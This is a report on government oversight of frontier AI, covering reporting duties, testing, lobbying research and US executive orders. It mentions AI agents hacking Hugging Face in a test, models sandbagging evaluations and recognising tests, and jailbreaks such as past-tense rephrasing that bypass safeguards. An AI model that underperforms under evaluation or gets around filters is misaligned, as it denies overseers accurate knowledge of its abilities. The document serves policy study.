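# How governments monitor and intervene in frontier AI development: transparency, state capacity and access to decision-makers

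## What a government needs in order to oversee frontier AI development

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frontier developers still decide most of what happens to a model before its public release. Governments take an interest because models that write software and help with research can also help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, and because developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will act as they intend.

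Until about 2023, governments mostly learned of a new model when its developer announced it (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Britain and the United States have since set up public bodies that test models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report on their models. How much these arrangements achieve depends on transparency (the flow of information from developers to government and the public), state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions), and who has access to the presidents, ministers and legislators who make those decisions.

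### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the stages in which developers build a frontier model. Staff first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad abilities. In post-training, they shape the model's behaviour by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers then connect the model to tools such as web search and add filters against harmful requests. The company can deploy the model externally, to customers, or internally, to its own staff.

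Before training starts, a government could ask the developer to report the planned run, its size and the abilities it expects the model to have. Belfield sketches how this duty to notify might grow into a duty to assess the risks and eventually a requirement to get permission, which regulators already impose on rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. This is also the easiest point to stop a dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier training run needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips, whereas a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. But nobody knows at this stage what the model will be able to do, so several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, as a rough proxy for its abilities.

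During training, the main concern is theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, has the model. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Officials could ask large data centres for usage reports, and inspect the centres, to check for undeclared training runs.

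Internal use is the stage that outsiders see least. After a public release, customers report problems, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer cooperates, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. Yet such a model often runs with fewer safeguards than the public version, and it may have permission to change the company's code or launch new training runs. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Unreleased models can also do harm outside the company. In July 2026, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) running on an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a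 platform for sharing models, during an internal test.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that a developer could answer about this stage. They include what share of computing goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) concluded that no governance of internal deployment existed. California and New York have since passed laws that require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries.

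Before a model is released, a government could want to see the developer's own test results and to get model access, meaning permission for outside testers to use the model. Model access lets an agency evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards before deployment, and an agency with the right powers can delay or block the release. After release, the government would want prompt reports of safety incidents. It can still order the developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

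During 2026, proposals for intervention moved to earlier points in this sequence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. By the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had outlined legislation that would also cover training. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes it, companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor.

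### Five requirements

To intervene sensibly at any of these stages, a government needs five things.

1. Information about what developers are building and using. Government starts from an information asymmetry, a situation in which one party knows things that bear on a decision and the other party does not. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did in internal tests. Much of this stays inside the company, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets.

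2. Expertise to interpret the information. A high score on a test of hacking skill does not translate by any agreed method into a level of risk, so somebody has to judge what it means. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write of the US government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this field and warn against spreading what there is over too many companies.

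3. Legal authority, both to demand information and to act on it. A law can grant one without the other. Under a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, regulators could request a company's code and model weights, but by Kwon and Casper's reading they could enforce nothing against a system that the company never released.

4. The means to carry out a decision: staff, money, computers and working procedures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test models before release, while developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Such a rule binds only as far as the agency can keep pace with every frontier release.

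5. A route by which findings reach the people who decide. A testing team may be sure that a model is dangerous while the minister has never heard of it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that senior officials approve thresholds in advance, so that a given capability or pattern of incidents sets off stricter controls automatically. The same officials also hear from the companies, whose access to decision-makers (the ability to put a case to them directly) can carry a warning upwards or outweigh one.

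Regulators need to know roughly what exists inside a company before they can order it to hand anything over, but without such an order they may never find out. Kwon and Casper see this circular problem in all the frameworks they compared, and it makes the choice of channels important.

### Where the information comes from

Governments can read developers' published documents for free. A safety framework sets out the tests and safeguards a developer promises, and a system card describes a particular model at release. Charnock and colleagues value these documents because outsiders can check a developer's later conduct against them. However, the developer chooses what goes into them, and its rivals and attackers read them too. Confidential reports to a regulator can therefore cover more, such as how a developer divides its computing power or where its safeguards are weak. But these reports do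 not prove that the developer's statements are true; California, for instance, receives summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data.

Testing lets officials examine AI systems themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the government testers found several ways round them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. A test that finds no problems is much less informative than one that does, for several reasons given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has bypassed safeguards that blocked the ordinary wording. Models in experiments have underperformed during evaluation, a behaviour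 known as sandbagging, and they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Testing also reveals little about what the company's own staff do with the model.

An audit examines the company's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices, and a small exercise suggests that outsiders can find flaws. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But an audit covers only one period, and a company free to choose its auditor could pick the most lenient. A framework from Anthropic, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would address the second problem by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

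Resident inspectors would monitor developers continuously, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at nuclear plants, where they have live access to monitoring data. The nearest proposal for AI is Amodei's September 2026 plan to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to each frontier developer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they could check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to follow. The evaluators would not be government officials, and they would need the company's consent until a law required their presence. The American Conservative doubts their independence because Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and another, METR, gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Companies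 also pay their financial auditors, an arrangement that has been used for a long time but has had some notorious failures.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that outsiders did not know to ask about. However, they come forward unpredictably and usually know only their own part of the company. They also need legal protection and an office that can handle secret technical material. Intelligence work covers what domestic law cannot reach, such as foreign developers and hidden data centres. Barnett mentions satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and records of chip purchases. These methods can locate hardware and suggest its scale, but they reveal little about what a model running on it can do.

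### What a test is worth: an illustrative example

Even with every channel of information open, officials will have to decide under uncertainty. They may act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence, or impose a useless or harmful rule if they act early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how much an imperfect test can help and when it cannot.

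Suppose a new model has a 3% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm, and delaying a safe one does 5. Releasing a safe model or delaying a dangerous one does no harm. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| No test; release everything | 0.03 × 100 | 3.00 |
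| No test; delay everything | 0.97 × 5 | 4.85 |
| Test; delay only flagged models | (0.03 × 0.2 × 100) + (0.97 × 0.1 × 5) | 1.09 |
| Test; no power to delay | 0.03 × 100 | 3.00 |
| Test half of the models; delay those it flags | (0.5 × 3.00) + (0.5 × 1.09) | 2.04 |

Without a test, the best policy is to release everything, at an expected loss of 3. Delaying only the flagged models cuts the loss to about 1.1, of which 0.6 comes from dangerous models that the test misses and the rest from delaying safe models that it wrongly flags. If the government cannot delay a release and the developer will not do so voluntarily, even a perfectly accurate test does not reduce the loss. Nor does a result that reaches the minister a week after the release. An agency with the staff to test only half of the models gets half of the benefit, which illustrates the Institute for Security and Technology's point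 about capacity.

An official who delays every flagged model will be delaying a safe one about four times in five. Delay is still the right decision, because releasing a flagged model carries an expected loss of about 20, against about 4 for delaying it. But it is hard to defend in public, because people see the false alarms and not the disasters that were avoided. If sandbagging halves the test's detection rate to 40%, the expected loss rises to about 2.3. If the test wrongly flags about half of all safe models, acting on its results is no better than having no test.

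### Whether the option to intervene could disappear

The calculation assumes that a government able to delay a model today will be able to do so next year. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes this in *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper. The paper starts from a plan under which states would prohibit training runs above a compute limit, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett identifies fifteen ways the plan could become unworkable and sorts them into four groups.

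| Group | Pathways, with Barnett's rating of how far each could be reversed |
|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | Losing track of existing chips (difficult); losing track of new chip production (difficult); subversion of chip monitoring (reversible) |
| Erosion of training limits | Training across many scattered sites (difficult); more efficient algorithms (almost impossible); new methods, including heavier computing at the time of use (almost impossible); failure of research restrictions (difficult) |
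| Catastrophically dangerous models | Development, release, and release of models that can run autonomously (all almost impossible) |
| Political feasibility | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it (difficult); AI companies' influence (reversible); states' refusal of verification (reversible); weak deterrence (reversible); geopolitical change (difficult) |

Much of the argument depends on two mechanisms, algorithmic progress and the copying of model weights. Barnett reports estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 1,000 units of computing today would take fewer than 40 in three years, so a fixed limit on computing would let through more and more capable models. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk,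 and normal training leaves copies on many machines. A government that ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model therefore could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone.

Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act before they have clear signals. To track capabilities, governments should at least protect whistleblowers and require developers to report on capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. They could also use audits, resident inspectors and interviews with researchers. Barnett also suggests using chips that report their own location, and preferring to rent out computing power rather than sell chips to many small buyers.

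The ratings are one researcher's judgement and don't include probabilities. Some are open to question. For example, Barnett rates AI companies' influence as reversible but expects their political and economic power to grow. The plan also requires the United States and China to accept intrusive inspection of each other, which Barnett thinks is unlikely today. It is harder to dispute the narrower claim that any power to prevent a model's weights from becoming public must exist beforehand, because no later law can withdraw them.

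### Building capacity early, and the case against

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends many of the same measures but is more optimistic. They assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. They think it would be a mistake to leave matters to the market, because competition rewards haste and the gravest harms would fall on outsiders. They also reject strict precaution, since officials who do not yet understand the risks cannot know what to restrict, and developers may move abroad. Instead, they want governments to prepare to regulate, with reporting duties, protected channels for whistleblowers, the capacity to test models, and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise much existing AI regulation, likewise say that improving policymakers' and the public's understanding is arguably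 the chief task of a frontier AI regime for now. By June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much a frontier model could do in cyberattacks, Amodei was writing that modest steps of this kind were not enough.

Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, but critics of stronger proposals expect a greater one. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs that new ones cannot, and The American Conservative predicts a cartel of established developers. Belfield partly answers this concern by arguing that only a few very rich companies can train frontier models, and that paperwork costs them a small fraction of what a training run does. This argument works for reporting duties but is weaker for compulsory waiting periods, where the burden is lost time, and for standards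 that the incumbents help to write. Such standards risk regulatory capture, meaning policy that serves the industry instead of the public.

Warnings can also be wrong. The Blaze recalls that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive, in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director, for fear of fake news and spam. This was a false alarm in the sense used in the example above. A government can tolerate many false alarms if each delay is short, but the case for delay weakens quickly if reviews take too long or officials treat every more powerful model as suspect.

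Detailed reports held by a government are a target for spies, and companies worry that the reports will expose their trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. This protects the companies, but the public cannot judge whether the regulator has understood the details.

The last worry is that the state will misuse its power. Officials who can block dangerous models may be tempted to block one because its maker has annoyed them or because of its output. The Blaze fears that an international regime would import foreign restrictions on speech. The risk exists even without new legislation. In a 2026 commentary, the Institute for Law & AI objects to the use of legally questionable powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. It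 wants a statute to fix this as soon as possible.

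## What research shows about access to decision-makers

Who gets to argue their case to legislators affects whether such a statute passes and what it contains. Political scientists and economists have studied this for decades, mostly in the US Congress and mostly on subjects other than AI. There is good evidence on who gets a meeting, mixed evidence on whether meetings change decisions, and very little evidence on whether those changes serve the public.

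### Who gets a meeting

Members of Congress have little time, and they need both policy information and electoral support, including campaign money. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, which examines lobbying for foreign interests, they tend to give their time to people who can offer something in return.

It is hard to show that donations themselves win access to politicians. Donors tend to give to politicians who agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them, so donors might get more meetings even if the money made no difference. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, addressed this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices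 of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party and none yet a cosponsor of the bill, to request a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The experimenters sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and chose one office in each group at random. CREDO told the chosen offices that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and told the others that they were "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same.

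| Most senior person the office offered | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" | p-value (the chance of so large a gap if the label made no difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
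| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The donor label made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but it made a meeting with somebody senior more than three times as likely. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because few offices offered the member in person (five of 64 with the donor label, against three of 127 without it). CREDO never suggested that the visitors had given to the member they wanted to see, so a large donor who knows the member personally probably does better.

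The experiment provides almost no evidence about votes. Congress never voted on the bill, and only nine members cosponsored it during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups. Several offices that never answered the emails ended up supporting it.

The result also may not hold at other levels of government. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a field experiment using freedom of information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. But municipalities are legally required to answer such requests, so they have less room for favouritism than congressional offices do when scheduling meetings.

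### Connections and expertise

Companies often hire lobbyists who can get them access to officials. People with experience in the federal government brought in 56% of US lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Their clients might be paying for their expertise or for their contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the two by looking at what happens when a senator leaves office, because a lobbyist who once worked for that senator then loses a contact but keeps the expertise.

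Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue relative to lobbyists whose former employers stayed in office. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and the typical loss was about $182,000 a year. Losses were large for lobbyists whose former employers had sat on the powerful committees that handle taxes and spending, but not statistically detectable for those without a connection to these committees. The average effect was also too small to distinguish from zero when a member of the House left.

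Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that both connections and expertise play a role in lobbying. They studied about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They treated campaign donations to a politician as a sign of a connection, and work on a narrow range of issues as a sign of expertise. When a politician moved from, for example, a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to start working on defence. But politicians were more willing to deal with lobbyists from the other party if those lobbyists were experts. Both experts and well-connected lobbyists earned more than others, though the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when it held power, but specialists did not earn more when their issue became prominent in Congress.

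What clients pay is only indirect evidence of influence, since a company can pay for access for years without changing any law. Connections and information can also work together. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a trusted lobbyist may be valuable because a politician will believe the information he or she passes on.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their aim is to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by treating lobbying as a gift of information and labour. To influence a policy, a legislator has to draft amendments, negotiate and build support, with a small staff and many other issues to handle. A lobbyist works on only a few issues, knows far more about them, and can supply an ally with analysis, draft text, speeches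 and news of how colleagues are likely to vote.

Hall and Deardorff base their model on the economics of consumer choice. In it, a legislator divides limited effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else, and lobbying increases the effort available without changing the legislator's preferences. In a hypothetical example, an office spends 10 of its 40 weekly staff hours on AI, and a lobbyist's finished briefing saves it eight hours. If the office keeps the same proportions, it spends 12 of the 48 hours now available on AI, so AI gains two hours and other issues gain six.

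Most help, however, requires the office to contribute something too, for example by assigning an aide to develop the lobbyist's amendment. Suppose the lobbyist adds one hour for every hour the office spends on AI. Each hour the office spends on AI now achieves twice as much, so the office might raise its own share to 12 hours. AI then gets 24 hours, while time for other issues drops from 30 hours to 28. The AI bill moves forward and other work is delayed, even though the legislator's opinions haven't changed.

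On these assumptions, outside help should matter most where officials have little expertise. An office with an AI specialist can check a lobbyist's draft or write a better one, but an office without a specialist may have to choose between using the draft and doing nothing. However, Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to favour the most productive offices, such as those of committee chairs, where the same help achieves more. A junior member with a small staff may therefore depend more on lobbyists yet see fewer of them. In a later model, *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, Ellis and Groll show how policymakers can themselves induce lobbyists to subsidise their work.

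The theory also explains why legislators make time for think tanks and public-interest groups that have no campaign money to offer. Good research is enough to get a meeting. But research and professional lobbyists cost money, and businesses have more of it. Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbying can distort representation even when no legislator acts improperly. Legislators work sincerely for causes they believe in, but they spend less time on causes whose supporters cannot afford lobbyists.

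### Whether lobbying changes policy

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 federal policy issues and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. They estimated that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Using the same data, which cover 1999 to 2002, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2014) report in *Partners in Advocacy* that the side with more contributions from political action committees, which channel money to election campaigns, won 50% of the time, while the side with more high-level government officials won 78% of the time.

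Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that official support is partly a result of a campaign's strength, because officials have little time and prefer to lead where they expect to win. We therefore cannot infer that recruiting an official raises a campaign's chances from 50% to 78%. Mahoney and Baumgartner also find that officials respond more to everyone lined up on an issue, including other officials, than to any single group's resources. A company's budget may thus matter less than the number and variety of its allies.

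These findings are compatible with the experiment on donors, since money can get a group a meeting with a chief of staff without getting it a law. The Cato Institute's review of the book notes that money does secure a place in Washington lobbying, and that the issues of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda. A study of issues that lobbyists are already working on cannot measure that kind of advantage.

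The same study also found a very strong bias in favour of existing policy. This matters for frontier AI because, where few binding rules exist, a company that opposes regulation gets what it wants if nothing changes. A developer or safety group that wants a new law has a harder task, even if it has as much money. A high failure rate among lobbying campaigns therefore does not mean that companies lack influence, since some of them want no new law to pass.

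### How AI companies influence policy

Research on AI lobbying is much newer and relies more on what insiders say. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and other organisations, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

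| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose a race with China; promoting companies' own safety policies as a model for rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data; publicising favourable examples |
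| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to industry engineers and celebrated chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

These counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random. More experts named agenda-setting than direct advocacy, and only four named donations and gifts. If the experts are right, much of the influence happens before anybody drafts a bill. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to move an argument into technical detail, where they know more than the officials do.

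Wei and colleagues also collected examples of the connections the economists tried to price. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but a company of its size might have got it anyway.

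Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one shared Belfield's view that the cost of training already keeps most competitors out. This gives little support to the prediction, common among opponents of Amodei's proposals, that regulation would create a cartel. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, also concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Both works predate Amodei's 2026 proposals, so they cannot settle what those proposals would do.

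Two studies from 2026 use larger bodies of evidence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Among the most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, which fits the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting. But the study counted what journalists reported companies and governments doing, and didn't measure whether those actions changed any rules.

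In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined a more formal channel, the written comments that anybody can submit when US federal agencies invite views on proposed rules or on questions they are considering. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 such invitations concerning AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is the opposite of the pattern some scholars worry about, in which companies use the process to overwhelm agencies with technical material.

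Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture policy through public comments alone. One possible reason is that companies with good access to officials have less need to make their case in public comments. Comments may also carry limited weight. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

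### Consultation and capture

An agency that refused to meet companies would avoid their influence but know even less about unreleased models, internal use and security. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge and a view of what is going on. However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise are not disinterested. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials with experience of fighting cybercrime. The exchange's representatives mixed really useful information with points that happened to suit the company. Legislators need some independent knowledge to tell the two apart.

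Definitions of regulatory capture differ on where legitimate influence ends. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a broad one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who includes any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that standard, almost every successful consultation is capture. Wei and colleagues require that the policy go against the public interest and that it result from industry's influence on policymakers. Their definition excludes bad rules that officials thought up by themselves and good rules that companies asked for.

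The narrower definition is more useful but difficult to apply. Proving capture requires showing what officials would have done without the company's influence and that the public would have been better off, not just that the company likes the rule. People especially disagree about what would have been better for the public. The experts in the interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness. When a government weakens a testing requirement after meeting developers, a person who puts safety first may see capture where another sees a sensible correction.

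Observers can often judge how officials reached a decision more easily than whether it was the right one. Consultation is better when officials can check what a company tells them, hear from its critics before settling on a draft, and decide against the company without losing their only source of information. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for AI research, and better access for civil society, especially when officials are first framing a proposal. They also favour disclosure of lobbying, although most of their experts doubted it would be enough.

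Some of these remedies conflict with a government's other needs. Limits on moving between government and industry make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models, and wider consultation takes time. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in congressional offices. One former staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Company-funded staff may prevent mistakes, or they may bring their sponsors' assumptions with them, and an office with no other experts will struggle to tell which.

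## US presidential orders on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

A federal law needs majorities in both houses of Congress. A president can issue an executive order alone, so its supporters have far fewer people to persuade. The order directs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. The next president can cancel it in a day. In less than three years, US policy on frontier AI went from compulsory reporting to no reporting duty, and then to voluntary testing and a signed pledge of self-regulation.

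### Compulsory reporting under Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its provisions were instructions to agencies on matters such as discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI, but Section 4.2 applied to companies (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The section's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from businesses in the interests of national defence.

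Until the Commerce Department wrote definitions of its own, two thresholds decided who had to report:

- Models: training compute of more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.
- Computing clusters: machines in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

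A developer above the model threshold had to report its current and planned training, how it protected that training from attackers, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The owner of a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. *House Document 118-75*, a message from Biden to Congress, also describes reporting rules covering foreigners who rent American cloud computing, including to train large models. Those rules rested on emergency powers over malicious cyber activity.

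In January 2024 the White House announced that it was using the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. That September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions.

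The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the order's use of a Cold War defence law to impose testing and reporting duties on AI developers. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No court had ruled on this use of the law by then, and the Commerce Department never finished its rule.

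Biden's order gave nobody the power to stop a training run or a release. Its main advantage was that officials would have heard about a model months before it existed. No federal arrangement since then has required such early notice.

### What a compute threshold catches and misses

A developer can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

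Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations the computer does per parameter for each token. It does about one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change.

For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the reporting threshold. If the developer stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the developer would not have to report the model, although the two models would probably have very similar abilities.

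The cluster threshold fits the model threshold quite well. A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum speed, so training would take about a month. In 2023 such a cluster would have needed around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Officials who knew of every cluster that size would have known most of the places where anybody could quickly train a reportable model.

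But the number of operations is only loosely related to what a model can do. Many recent models use a small part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, the same 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a finished model reason for longer before it responds, which adds nothing to training compute. Algorithms also improve, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold every year. Barnett raises this problem about any limit on computing.

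Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but a lower one would cover more harmless models. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed it.

### Mythos Preview and Executive Order 14409

Trump did not issue an order on reviewing frontier models until June 2026. In the meantime, some developers let CAISI test their models by agreement.

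By most accounts, an announcement from Anthropic in April 2026 changed the administration's mind. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access at first and about 200 by 2 June. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called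 the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the model. No federal law had required Anthropic to disclose the danger or hold the model back.

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. Much of it concerns the government's own cyber defences. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, must issue binding directives to other agencies. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

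Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, 60 days to complete two tasks. The first was to develop classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the director of the NSA deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The second was to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to such models. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, had only a consulting role.

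| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations of training compute | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
| What developers do | Must report plans, security and test results | May offer the government access to the model |
| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
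| Main agencies | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

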